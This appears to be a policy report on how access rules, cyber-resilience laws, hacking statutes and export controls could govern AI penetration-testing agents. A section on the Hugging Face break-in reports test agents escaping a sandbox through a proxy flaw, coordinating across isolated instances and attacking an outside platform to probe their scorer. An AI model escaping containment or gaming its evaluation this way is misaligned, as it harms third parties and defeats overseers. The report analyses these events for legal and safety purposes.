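Anthropic has partly answered Schneier's complaint that the public must trust it. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. When the details become public, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic has not changed them. But outsiders have no similar way to check whether Anthropic applied its access criteria fairly, so the objection is still strong. A law could address it by requiring developers to explain each refusal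 of access and allow an independent appeal.

### When anyone can download a similar model

Access rules work only while attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Since November, anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Claude Mythos 5 on some of AISI's tests.

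The best argument for a temporary restriction is that it still gives defenders time. Glasswing members had seven months to repair their own products between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, the lag AISI estimated in July, developers could keep vetted defenders a few months ahead by restricting each new generation in turn. Some attackers will also continue to use commercial services even when they have alternatives, as the GTG-1002 group did, and providers can detect them through the logs.

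Companies take a median of 43 days to install a patch, so a seven-month head start is long enough if the patch exists. By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The head start therefore helped large companies with their own security teams much more than the volunteers whose code those companies also use. It would help everyone more if developers paid for people to check flaws and write fixes, as well as for models to find them. Anthropic says it is discussing with others how to expand this work.

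Strict access rules could also push legitimate businesses towards models that nobody monitors. The small firm can't currently sell its agent on Mythos or under Daybreak's standard terms, but it can build the same product on Kimi K3.1 Pro without anyone's permission. The agent might protect the firm's customers well, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have any record if a customer used it to attack someone else.

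## Could product-security and infrastructure laws cover security agents?

A developer's access rules have no effect once the small firm builds its penetration-testing agent on an open-weight model. Cybersecurity laws could still cover the firm, because they apply to companies that sell connected products or run important services, whichever model those companies use. The laws also come with regulators, reporting channels and fines. But they are meant to protect possible targets, so they set no limit on how well an agent may attack. They can require the agent to be hard to hack, or a hospital to defend itself against agents.

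The EU has separate laws for products (the Cyber Resilience Act), essential services (the NIS2 Directive) and finance (the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA). The UK has resilience rules for financial firms and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in its final stages in Parliament. The US relies heavily on duties to report incidents.

| Regime | Whom it binds | What triggers its duties | Does the small firm's agent fall within it now? | What amendment would bring it in? |
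|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products | A sale in the EU, or an exploited flaw in the product | Yes, if customers install it, but only as a product to secure | A requirement on harm through misuse, with a capability test |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Work in the sector, or a significant incident | No, because the firm is too small | No size exemption for suppliers of security agents |
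| DORA | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Work in finance, a major incident, or a scheduled attack test | Only through its contracts with banks | Conditions for agents that carry out attack tests |
| UK Bill | Essential services, data centres, larger IT providers and designated suppliers | Work in the sector, designation, or a significant incident | Probably not, unless a regulator designates the firm | Hacking ability as a ground for designation |
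| UK financial rules | Banks, insurers and other regulated firms | Work in finance | Only as a tool that a bank buys or a threat it faces | Patching deadlines tied to attackers' abilities |
| US reporting rules | Critical infrastructure operators and listed companies | A serious incident | No | A reporting duty for whoever runs the agent |

### The penetration-testing agent under the Cyber Resilience Act

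The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) aims to ensure that products reach the market with fewer vulnerabilities and that manufacturers take security seriously throughout a product's life. It came into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. The rules on the bodies that assess products began to apply on 11 June 2026, and the reporting duties on 11 September 2026. The design requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

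The Act covers "products with digital elements", broadly meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. The small firm's agent is one of these, and selling it is a commercial activity because the firm charges for it. The model inside the agent may be treated differently, because a free open-source component that other manufacturers build into their products counts as being on the market only if its original maker earns money from it. A developer that gave its model away and earned nothing from it might have few or no duties, while the firm using the model would have all of a manufacturer's duties. However, many developers of open-weight models also sell access to them, and a regulator might treat that as earning money from the component. It is also unclear whether an open-weight model counts as open-source software, because the Act's definition requires openly shared source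 code and some developers publish little more than the parameters.

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies also depends on how the firm delivers the agent. If customers install the agent and it depends on the firm's server, the Act treats the server as part of the product. If customers only log in to a website, the firm is probably selling software as a service, which the Act leaves to NIS2. NIS2 generally covers cloud providers only if they are at least medium-sized, so a firm with a dozen employees that sells this way would fall outside both laws. That firm could avoid the Cyber Resilience Act by moving the same agent from customers' computers to its own.

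If the Act covers the agent, the firm must next work out who will assess it. Stricter assessment applies to listed "important" and "critical" products, which include smart door locks, baby monitors and connected toys. The lists don't mention penetration-testing tools, so the firm can normally assess the agent itself. These priorities are reasonable for preventing attacks on products, since an intruder who takes over a baby monitor can watch a child, but less so for preventing attacks carried out with them.

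The firm then checks the agent against the security requirements in Annex I. The agent must go on sale with no known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must also protect data, keep out unauthorised users and receive security updates. To comply, the firm would have to encrypt its records of each customer's weaknesses, control who can give the agent orders, and make it resist instructions planted in a file on the target network. These duties are worthwhile because anyone who hijacked the agent would have a hacking tool already running inside the customer's network.

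Suppose the firm has two versions of the agent. One solves only simple capture-the-flag puzzles and stores its reports without a password. The other takes over a well-defended corporate network every time it tries, and its reports and controls are secure. The Act would keep the weaker agent off the market and allow the stronger one.

Two provisions come closer to covering the harm an agent can do to others. Annex I requires manufacturers to minimise a product's negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. That would apply to an agent that crashed another company's server by mistake, but not obviously to one that copied the server's files, since the service would stay available.

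Article 57 is broader and lets national authorities act against a product that meets every requirement but still presents a significant cybersecurity risk, if it also endangers, for example, people's health or essential services. The Act defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident and doesn't expressly limit this to incidents that affect the product itself. A regulator could therefore argue that Article 57 covers a very capable hacking agent. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's aim of reducing vulnerabilities in products, and a manufacturer would have good grounds to challenge it in court. Even if the regulator won, the Act would still set no threshold for other developers to follow.

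### Reports of exploited flaws

The reporting duties already apply, including to products that went on sale before September. When a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send a first warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send them a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Small companies do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

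If a criminal obtained a copy of the firm's agent and used it to break into a hospital through an unknown flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, the software's maker would have to report the flaw once it learned of the attack. The small firm would have no such duty, because the flaw isn't in its product and the agent worked as intended. If the criminal instead exploited a flaw in the agent to steal a customer's test results, the firm would have to report.

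Regulators will therefore learn which products attackers exploit, but not necessarily which agents the attackers used. A modest amendment could require a manufacturer to report reliable evidence that someone has used its agent to break into a system without permission. These reports would provide some of the evidence on misuse that estimates of harm lack. However, the small firm would often have nothing to report, because it would receive no records from a criminal running a stolen copy.

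Moving penetration-testing agents onto the Act's "important" list would only make the check of their own security stricter. Regulating their ability to attack other systems would take a much larger amendment. Legislators would have to add a requirement about misuse, set a limit on how capable an agent may be, and choose a test.

A single member state couldn't easily add such a requirement. Recital 13 prevents national governments from imposing extra cybersecurity requirements on the sale of products for matters that the Act harmonises. A government might argue that the Act doesn't cover offensive capability and so leaves it to national law. That argument is plausible, but companies would probably have to wait for a court to settle it.

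### NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 applies to organisations in listed sectors such as energy, transport, health and water, and to providers of certain IT services. They must manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by October 2024.

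A recital in NIS2 lists penetration testing among the services of "managed security service providers", which are within the directive's scope. A testing company with 60 employees could therefore have duties under NIS2, though the size limit would usually exempt the small firm. Parliament and the Council could remove that limit for suppliers of security agents, as NIS2 already does for some providers of internet infrastructure. The small firm would then have to protect its own network and report serious incidents there, but it still wouldn't have to show that its agent was below any capability threshold.

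A more useful change would apply to the firm's customers. NIS2 could require a power company that runs a security agent to list the machines the agent may access, keep logs of its commands, and have someone on duty who can stop it. That would reduce the chance of the agent moving from an office network into industrial controls.

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, unusually requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers on live systems that support critical functions. Authorities select the firms whose failure would matter most, and these must normally be tested at least every three years. DORA also requires the testers to be reputable and technically capable, hold certification or follow a formal code of conduct, have independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test, and carry professional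 insurance.

Of the three EU laws, DORA comes closest to regulating offensive work, and its testing rules offer a good model for permission. The bank approves the scope, the authority reviews it, and somebody is answerable if the test goes wrong. But these conditions apply to the tester and the engagement rather than to the agent. If the small firm helped with such a test, the bank would have to check the firm's staff and insurance, but the firm could then sell the same agent to a furniture maker without meeting any of DORA's conditions. DORA's rules could require agents used in these tests to enforce the agreed scope automatically, which would make tests at banks safer but would not affect agents used elsewhere.

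The EU's simplification package has changed little here so far. Its AI part, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended timelines under the AI Act, according to SCL's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026). The wider package includes a single portal for reporting cyber incidents, but Mishcon de Reya describes it as still going through the legislative process after the AI part became law. In January, the Commission also proposed targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. A single portal would let a bank report an attack once instead of to several authorities, but it would not extend any duty to the attacker's tools.

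### The UK Bill and its AI amendment

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the country's 2018 rules for essential services. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes deadlines of 24 hours for a first report and 72 hours for a fuller one. Organisations would have to report a significant compromise of their systems even if it hadn't yet disrupted a service. Digital service providers, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT would also have to tell affected customers. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* puts the maximum fine at £17 million or 4% of global turnover, compared with €10 million or 2% under NIS2.

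The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December.

Members of both houses had tried to extend the Bill to AI well before the government did. In February, the opposition spokesman Ben Spencer proposed an amendment, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), on new kinds of failure involving autonomous systems. It would have required organisations to report whether an incident involved one, even if they had prevented the damage. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the Bill's list of digital services. She wanted to find out whether the Bill already covered large language models and chatbots, according to her note in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

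The AI minister told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how to cover cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI, including near misses (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later, the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and says secondary legislation and consultation will follow.

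Smith (2026) reads the Bill much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, and that ministers could sanction companies that refused. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, including an open-weight one, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a "critical supplier". The two accounts are compatible, since officials investigating an AI incident may well need access to the model. The power's reach will depend heavily on the secondary legislation.

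On Smith's reading, a model qualifies when an essential service depends on it, and its hacking ability matters little. A model that schedules repairs for a power company could qualify even if it were mediocre, but an excellent hacking model would not qualify if no essential service used it. If a water company hired the small firm, a regulator might have authority over both the firm and the developer of its open-weight model.

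Smith's main objection is that extra rules could delay the American and Chinese models Britain depends on, including for defence. She cites GovAI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK figure predates the new power, so it is evidence that delays happen, but it doesn't measure how many more this amendment would cause. Such delays would also affect the government. According to Narayan, two pilot programmes used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments.

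Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that ministers were also exploring ways to limit access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A power to do this would require a way to decide which systems qualify, which would bring back all the difficulties of setting a capability threshold. The October amendment, at least as Telecompaper describes it, avoids most of these difficulties by focusing on incidents.

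### Stricter in London, more lenient in Washington

UK financial regulators have responded to more capable attackers by expecting more of potential targets. On 15 May 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned in a joint statement on frontier AI that the latest models could already do some cyber tasks better than individual skilled practitioners, and much faster. Hopkins (2026) explains in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* that the statement creates no new rules but signals closer scrutiny under existing ones.

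The statement covers governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection and recovery. Boards should understand the risk well enough to oversee it, and firms may need to patch more often and automate more of the work. Firms should also consider AI-enabled defences. A bank might therefore buy the small firm's agent partly because its supervisors expect the bank to find weaknesses faster. Hopkins adds that once-adequate security measures could quickly become insufficient. In effect, the regulators expect stronger defences as attackers become more capable, though they haven't specified which capabilities matter or how much stronger the defences should be.

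In the US, the trend is towards leniency. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write detailed rules requiring reports to it within 72 hours of a serious incident and 24 hours of a ransom payment. Bank regulators adopted a 36-hour deadline in 2021. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. These duties all fall on the organisation that suffers the incident.

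On 13 November 2026, the White House's AI task force said it would encourage regulators to be lenient with victims of AI-powered attacks for at least 12 months. It argued that earlier standards for taking action "may be outdated" and that strict enforcement could discourage organisations from reporting. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, agrees that punishing a company for settings that were adequate last year would be perverse, but wants the government to do more to help organisations adapt, such as by giving them more freedom to experiment with AI defences.

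Leniency about reports is easier to defend than leniency about poor security, and the task force's stated reason supports it much more strongly. Quick reports help others block the same attack, but leaving a known flaw open for months would have been careless even before AI.

Reporting by victims also works badly when the victim doesn't know what happened. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, reports that Narayan warned in October that a major attack on the UK similar to a recent healthcare breach in Australia was "likely, if not inevitable". In the Australian case, OpenAI's agents got into the Medicare systems, and the prime minister complained that the company took far too long to reveal it. A deadline that starts when the victim learns of an attack is little use if the developer finds out first. Legislators could fix this by requiring whoever runs an agent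 to notify both the regulator and the owner of any system it enters without permission. The duty would depend on what the agent did, so no one would have to measure its capability first.

### Extend the old laws or write a new one?

Speed is the best reason to extend existing laws. An EU authority that can already remove an unsafe product from sale wouldn't need new inspectors to remove a hacking agent. Under the UK Bill, the Secretary of State could extend the rules to more sectors and update their requirements (Gowling WLG, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*), so the government might not need another Act. Companies would also deal with regulators they already know.

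These laws fit less well when the aim is to limit capability. The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercial products, but a criminal can use a free model and a homemade harness. NIS2 and the UK Bill cover services based on their importance, which doesn't measure how dangerous an agent would be in other hands. Their regulators specialise in keeping hospitals and power stations running, and few will have tested whether a model can exploit a browser. Simply adding "AI agents" to the lists of covered products and services would burden penetration-testing firms with paperwork and barely affect intruders. A UK minister made a similar point about burdens in the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* on Parallel Parliament, arguing that blanket coverage of whole new sectors would stifle growth.

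Existing laws could make good use of a capability threshold if crossing it triggered duties for the organisations that attackers target, instead of for developers. For example, if a public body found that a freely available model could turn most newly published fixes into working exploits within a day, regulators could require essential services to patch internet-facing systems within seven days. This would be a large change, since the median organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days to fix a flaw under attack. The deadline would protect hospitals from every attacker with a similar model, including those who ran it on their own machines, without restricting defenders' tools.

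This approach has its own drawbacks. Hospitals can't always update old medical equipment within a week, and some fixes depend on overworked volunteers who may not have written them yet. Regulators would have to accept alternatives, such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine or limiting which computers can reach it. They would also be asking the potential targets of attacks to pay for protection against a danger that model developers helped create, which may be hard to justify for a small water company.

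A duty to test a model before release, or a limit on who may have it, belongs in a new law or an amendment to an AI statute. Existing product-security and infrastructure laws set no threshold for model capability, and adding one to the Cyber Resilience Act would be nearly as much work as writing a separate law. The new law could still use their reporting and warning channels. A developer whose model crossed the threshold could submit its notice through the portal that manufacturers use to report exploited flaws, and the agencies that warn hospitals about those flaws could then warn them about the model.

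## Could hacking laws and export controls cover security agents?

Neither computer-crime laws nor export controls set a threshold for hacking ability. They seem a more natural place for a limit on security agents than product-security and infrastructure laws, because they apply to attackers and their suppliers. Product-security and infrastructure laws mostly regulate the targets of attacks. But computer-crime laws depend on whether a person had permission and what they intended, and export controls depend mainly on what an item was designed to do, who receives it and whether it crosses a border.

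### Permission and intent

The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its offences include intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as "protected". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken the Act when he took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that the clause in question covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who use their access for a bad reason.

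The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* works similarly. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised, even if the attempt fails.

The small firm can therefore make its penetration-testing agent as capable as it likes, provided the agent attacks only machines whose owners have agreed. But an engineer who knowingly uses the agent to attack a server without the owner's permission may be guilty under UK law, even if the agent is not capable enough to break in.

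The same rule can apply to researchers who look for flaws without permission. In May 2026, The Record reported on UK plans to reform the Act. Jen Ellis, a government adviser, said researchers had hoped for a legal defence covering good-faith security research, but the proposal was "much narrower". One supporter of a broader defence told Computer Weekly that attackers were already using AI to find zero-days, so a law that discouraged defenders from doing the same would increase the attackers' advantage.

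### Tools designed mainly for crime

Hacking laws can also apply to people who supply tools. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty, covers "misuse of devices". It requires countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, although a country can opt out of much of the article.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise between two options they had considered. If the article covered only tools designed exclusively for crime, prosecutors would have struggled to prove that a tool had no lawful use. Covering every tool would have left intent as the only difference between a criminal and a legitimate supplier. The compromise usually excludes dual-use tools. A supplier must also specifically intend the tool for use in an offence,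 and the article exempts tools made for authorised testing.

| Product | Designed or adapted mainly for crime? | Likely result under Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose open-weight model | No | Not covered |
| The small firm's agent | No, because the firm adapted it for authorised tests | Not covered |
| The same model, retrained to steal passwords and sold on a criminal forum | Yes | An offence, if the seller intends criminal use |
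| A crude password-stealing program with no AI | Yes | An offence, if the seller intends criminal use |

Article 6 can therefore cover a crude program while leaving out a model far better at hacking. The word "adapted" makes the article somewhat more useful against AI, because it covers a criminal who retrains a general model for theft. But the developer who published the model is liable only if they shared the criminal's purpose.

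UK law goes further than the treaty. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking, even if nobody designed it for that. A developer that publishes a very capable model probably expects at least one of its many users to use it for hacking. A court would have to decide whether the developer must believe that a typical copy is likely to be used this way, or only that some copy is. If one copy were enough, the offence could cover most capable open-weight models and many ordinary security tools.

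### The Hugging Face break-in

Computer-crime laws are written for cases where a person decides to break into a computer system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently without anyone deciding that they should.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The company had reduced the models' cyber safeguards and placed the agents in a sandbox whose only outside connection was a proxy for downloading software. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agents found a flaw in the proxy on 9 July and reached the internet. Two days later, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July.

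OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

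The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. However, the researchers who investigated spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records, and had no record of a small part of the activity.

The intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incident also showed how safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026).

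### Did anyone intend the intrusion?

If a human employee had done what the agents did, the CFAA case would be fairly simple, because the employee would have entered another company's systems without permission, knowing that this was outside the job. But a court cannot convict an AI agent, and OpenAI's staff had tried to keep the agents away from outside systems.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could rely on recklessness. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA applies when someone "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. On this theory, OpenAI took a known risk by switching off safeguards, telling capable models to exploit software and leaving them a link to the outside.

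However, this provision requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program in 1988 that caused far more disruption than he had expected, but he meant it to enter other people's computers. They also cite a case in which Porsche sent a software update to a customer's car and caused unintended damage, but Porsche meant to send the update. Both cases therefore support liability for unintended damage, but they give much weaker support for liability when the access was also unintended.

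OpenAI had set up the original targets for its own test, so it had permission to attack them, and its original intention was lawful. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI still intended its agents to hack something and they merely hit the wrong target, but that argument would be stronger if the original targets had belonged to someone else.

Anthropic's case would be even harder to prosecute. In July, the company disclosed that its models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations during cyber tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have intended access to those systems, and a model relying on its instructions might have treated the targets as part of the test.

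A June 2026 executive order directed US prosecutors to prioritise AI-enabled hacking, but it couldn't change what the CFAA requires them to prove. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

Mishcon de Reya finds a similar gap in UK law. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires a person to intend unauthorised access, so it does not clearly cover a company that was careless in designing, containing or releasing an agent. Parliament could create an offence of recklessly running an agent that breaks into someone else's computer. That offence wouldn't need a capability threshold, because the break-in would trigger it, but a threshold could help a court decide what was reckless. For example, the law might presume recklessness if a company ran a model above the threshold with its safeguards off and any route to the internet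 open.

Such an offence could discourage useful safety tests. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved the decision. The law could treat a thorough record as evidence against recklessness, though keeping one shouldn't protect a company that made a bad decision.

### California's suit

California has avoided the problem of criminal intent by using other laws. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares.

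Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

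OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. A company spokesman points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These steps are more relevant to what a court should order now than to whether OpenAI's precautions in July were adequate.

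The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its practices could matter more than the penalties, since it could specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests.

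A private victim could sue for negligence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks courts are unlikely to make AI developers pay for harm regardless of fault. Plaintiffs would have to show that a developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what precautions are reasonable. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that further incidents would make it easier to argue that a break-in was foreseeable.

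A published capability threshold could help a plaintiff even if no statute enforced it. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, High for cyber capability. A plaintiff could argue that the rating put the company on notice that the model needed stronger containment. But a developer might then avoid giving its models high ratings, so this approach would work better if someone else rated them.

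### What "intrusion software" means

Export controls apply before any attack, so they don't require proof that a particular intrusion was intentional. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, and each country puts those controls into its own law. In 2013, members added entries on "intrusion software" to the control list. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* names the spyware companies FinFisher and HackingTeam as intended targets of these entries.

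The definition requires intrusion software to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The entries control equipment and software specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technical information needed to develop it, but not intrusion software itself. Under these entries, a company could send an exploit abroad without a licence but might need one for the platform that delivers exploits to targets' phones.

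In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the entries, and the security industry objected strongly. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that security companies such as Symantec and FireEye said the definition covered legitimate products that change how other software runs. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* lists penetration-testing products and self-updating antivirus programs among the tools at risk. Antivirus software has to inspect and interfere with other programs, so a description of what spyware does to a computer can easily cover antivirus software too.

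The control on technical information could also have delayed security fixes. For example, an American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's browser might have needed to explain how to exploit it so the company could fix it. That explanation could have counted as technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might have had to wait for a licence while the browser's users remained exposed.

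The Commerce Department published 32 answers to common questions, which prompted more objections, and then withdrew the proposal. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the US had asked the other Wassenaar members to drop the control on technology for developing intrusion software. All 41 members at the time had to agree to any change, as Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* points out.

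In December 2017 the members narrowed the control but kept it. People no longer needed a licence to share technical information for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The members also exempted certain tools that only deliver updates with the system owner's permission. A participant in the negotiations, writing in The Hill, called the progress substantial. SecurityWeek reported that the wording was still broad enough to harm security research.

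### Licences by customer and purpose

The US adopted the controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. The rule also created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send many controlled items abroad without a licence. Whether the exception applies depends largely on the customer and the intended use. The *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, explain how it works.

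Suppose the small firm were American and wanted to send controlled penetration-testing software abroad.

| Customer | Does the firm need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A private manufacturer in France | No |
| A private bank in China | No |
| A private manufacturer in China | Yes, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A government ministry in China | Yes |
| Any customer in Iran | Yes |
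| Any customer the firm has reason to know will attack computers without permission | Yes |

The product is the same in every row. Even wanting to protect a network isn't always enough to qualify for an exemption. A Chinese company that only wants to improve its security doesn't qualify under the exemption for vulnerability disclosure, because the recipient must be responsible for fixing a vulnerability or coordinating the fix. BIS also describes an American who trains a foreign company's defenders in a country of concern. The training needs no licence if only the company's own security staff attend, but may need one if government officials join them.

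This is much more precise than the 2015 draft but also more complicated. Many penetration-testing tools use encryption, which puts them under a different set of export rules. The small firm might need a lawyer to find out which table applies.

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, revised in 2021, includes the Wassenaar entries in its control list. It also has a rule for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, meaning those specially designed to covertly monitor people through their data. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn it that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter discovers this itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. An agent built to test a bank's servers would probably fall outside this rule because it was not specially designed to spy on people, even if a government could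 use it that way.

### Do models and agents count?

The intrusion-software entries fit an agent's harness better than the model inside it. A general-purpose model can write exploits but was not specially designed to do so, whereas the small firm specially designed its harness to direct the model through an attack. That harness could well count as software for generating or commanding intrusion software, if the exploits it produces meet the definition.

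| What the firm or developer provides | Do the US intrusion-software controls apply? |
|---|---|
| The weights of a closed general-purpose model | Probably not, because the model was not specially designed for intrusion |
| The firm's unpublished harness | Quite possibly, unless encryption puts it under other rules |
| An exploit that the agent writes | No, although military exploits may fall under arms rules |
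| Remote use of an agent on a US server | No, according to BIS's 2022 guidance |
| An open-weight model or a published harness | No, because published software is outside these export rules |

Because published software is excluded, the firm might need a licence to send its harness to one Chinese manufacturer but not to publish it for everyone in the world. The exclusion makes more sense for ordinary research, since scientists couldn't publish freely if they needed a licence for every foreign reader. For open-weight models, however, it removes controls from the copies that are hardest to monitor. The EU has a similar exclusion for software in the public domain.

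The US nearly imposed export controls on AI models based on training compute. A January 2025 rule would have required a licence to send many countries the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, so the control would have loosened as open-weight models improved. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule.

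### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department went further than its own guidance by sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the US. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

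Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to abilities such as finding zero-days and writing exploits. The concern was therefore cyber capability, but the letter applied to named models and set no general threshold for other developers.

The department relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence and on its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown questions whether these powers extend that far. The department had controlled software and technology, and had listed model weights in the unenforced 2025 rule, but it had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions that remote use of software on a US server was not an export. A bill then before Congress,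 the Remote Access Security Act, would have given it authority over remote access, which suggests that its existing authority was at least doubtful.

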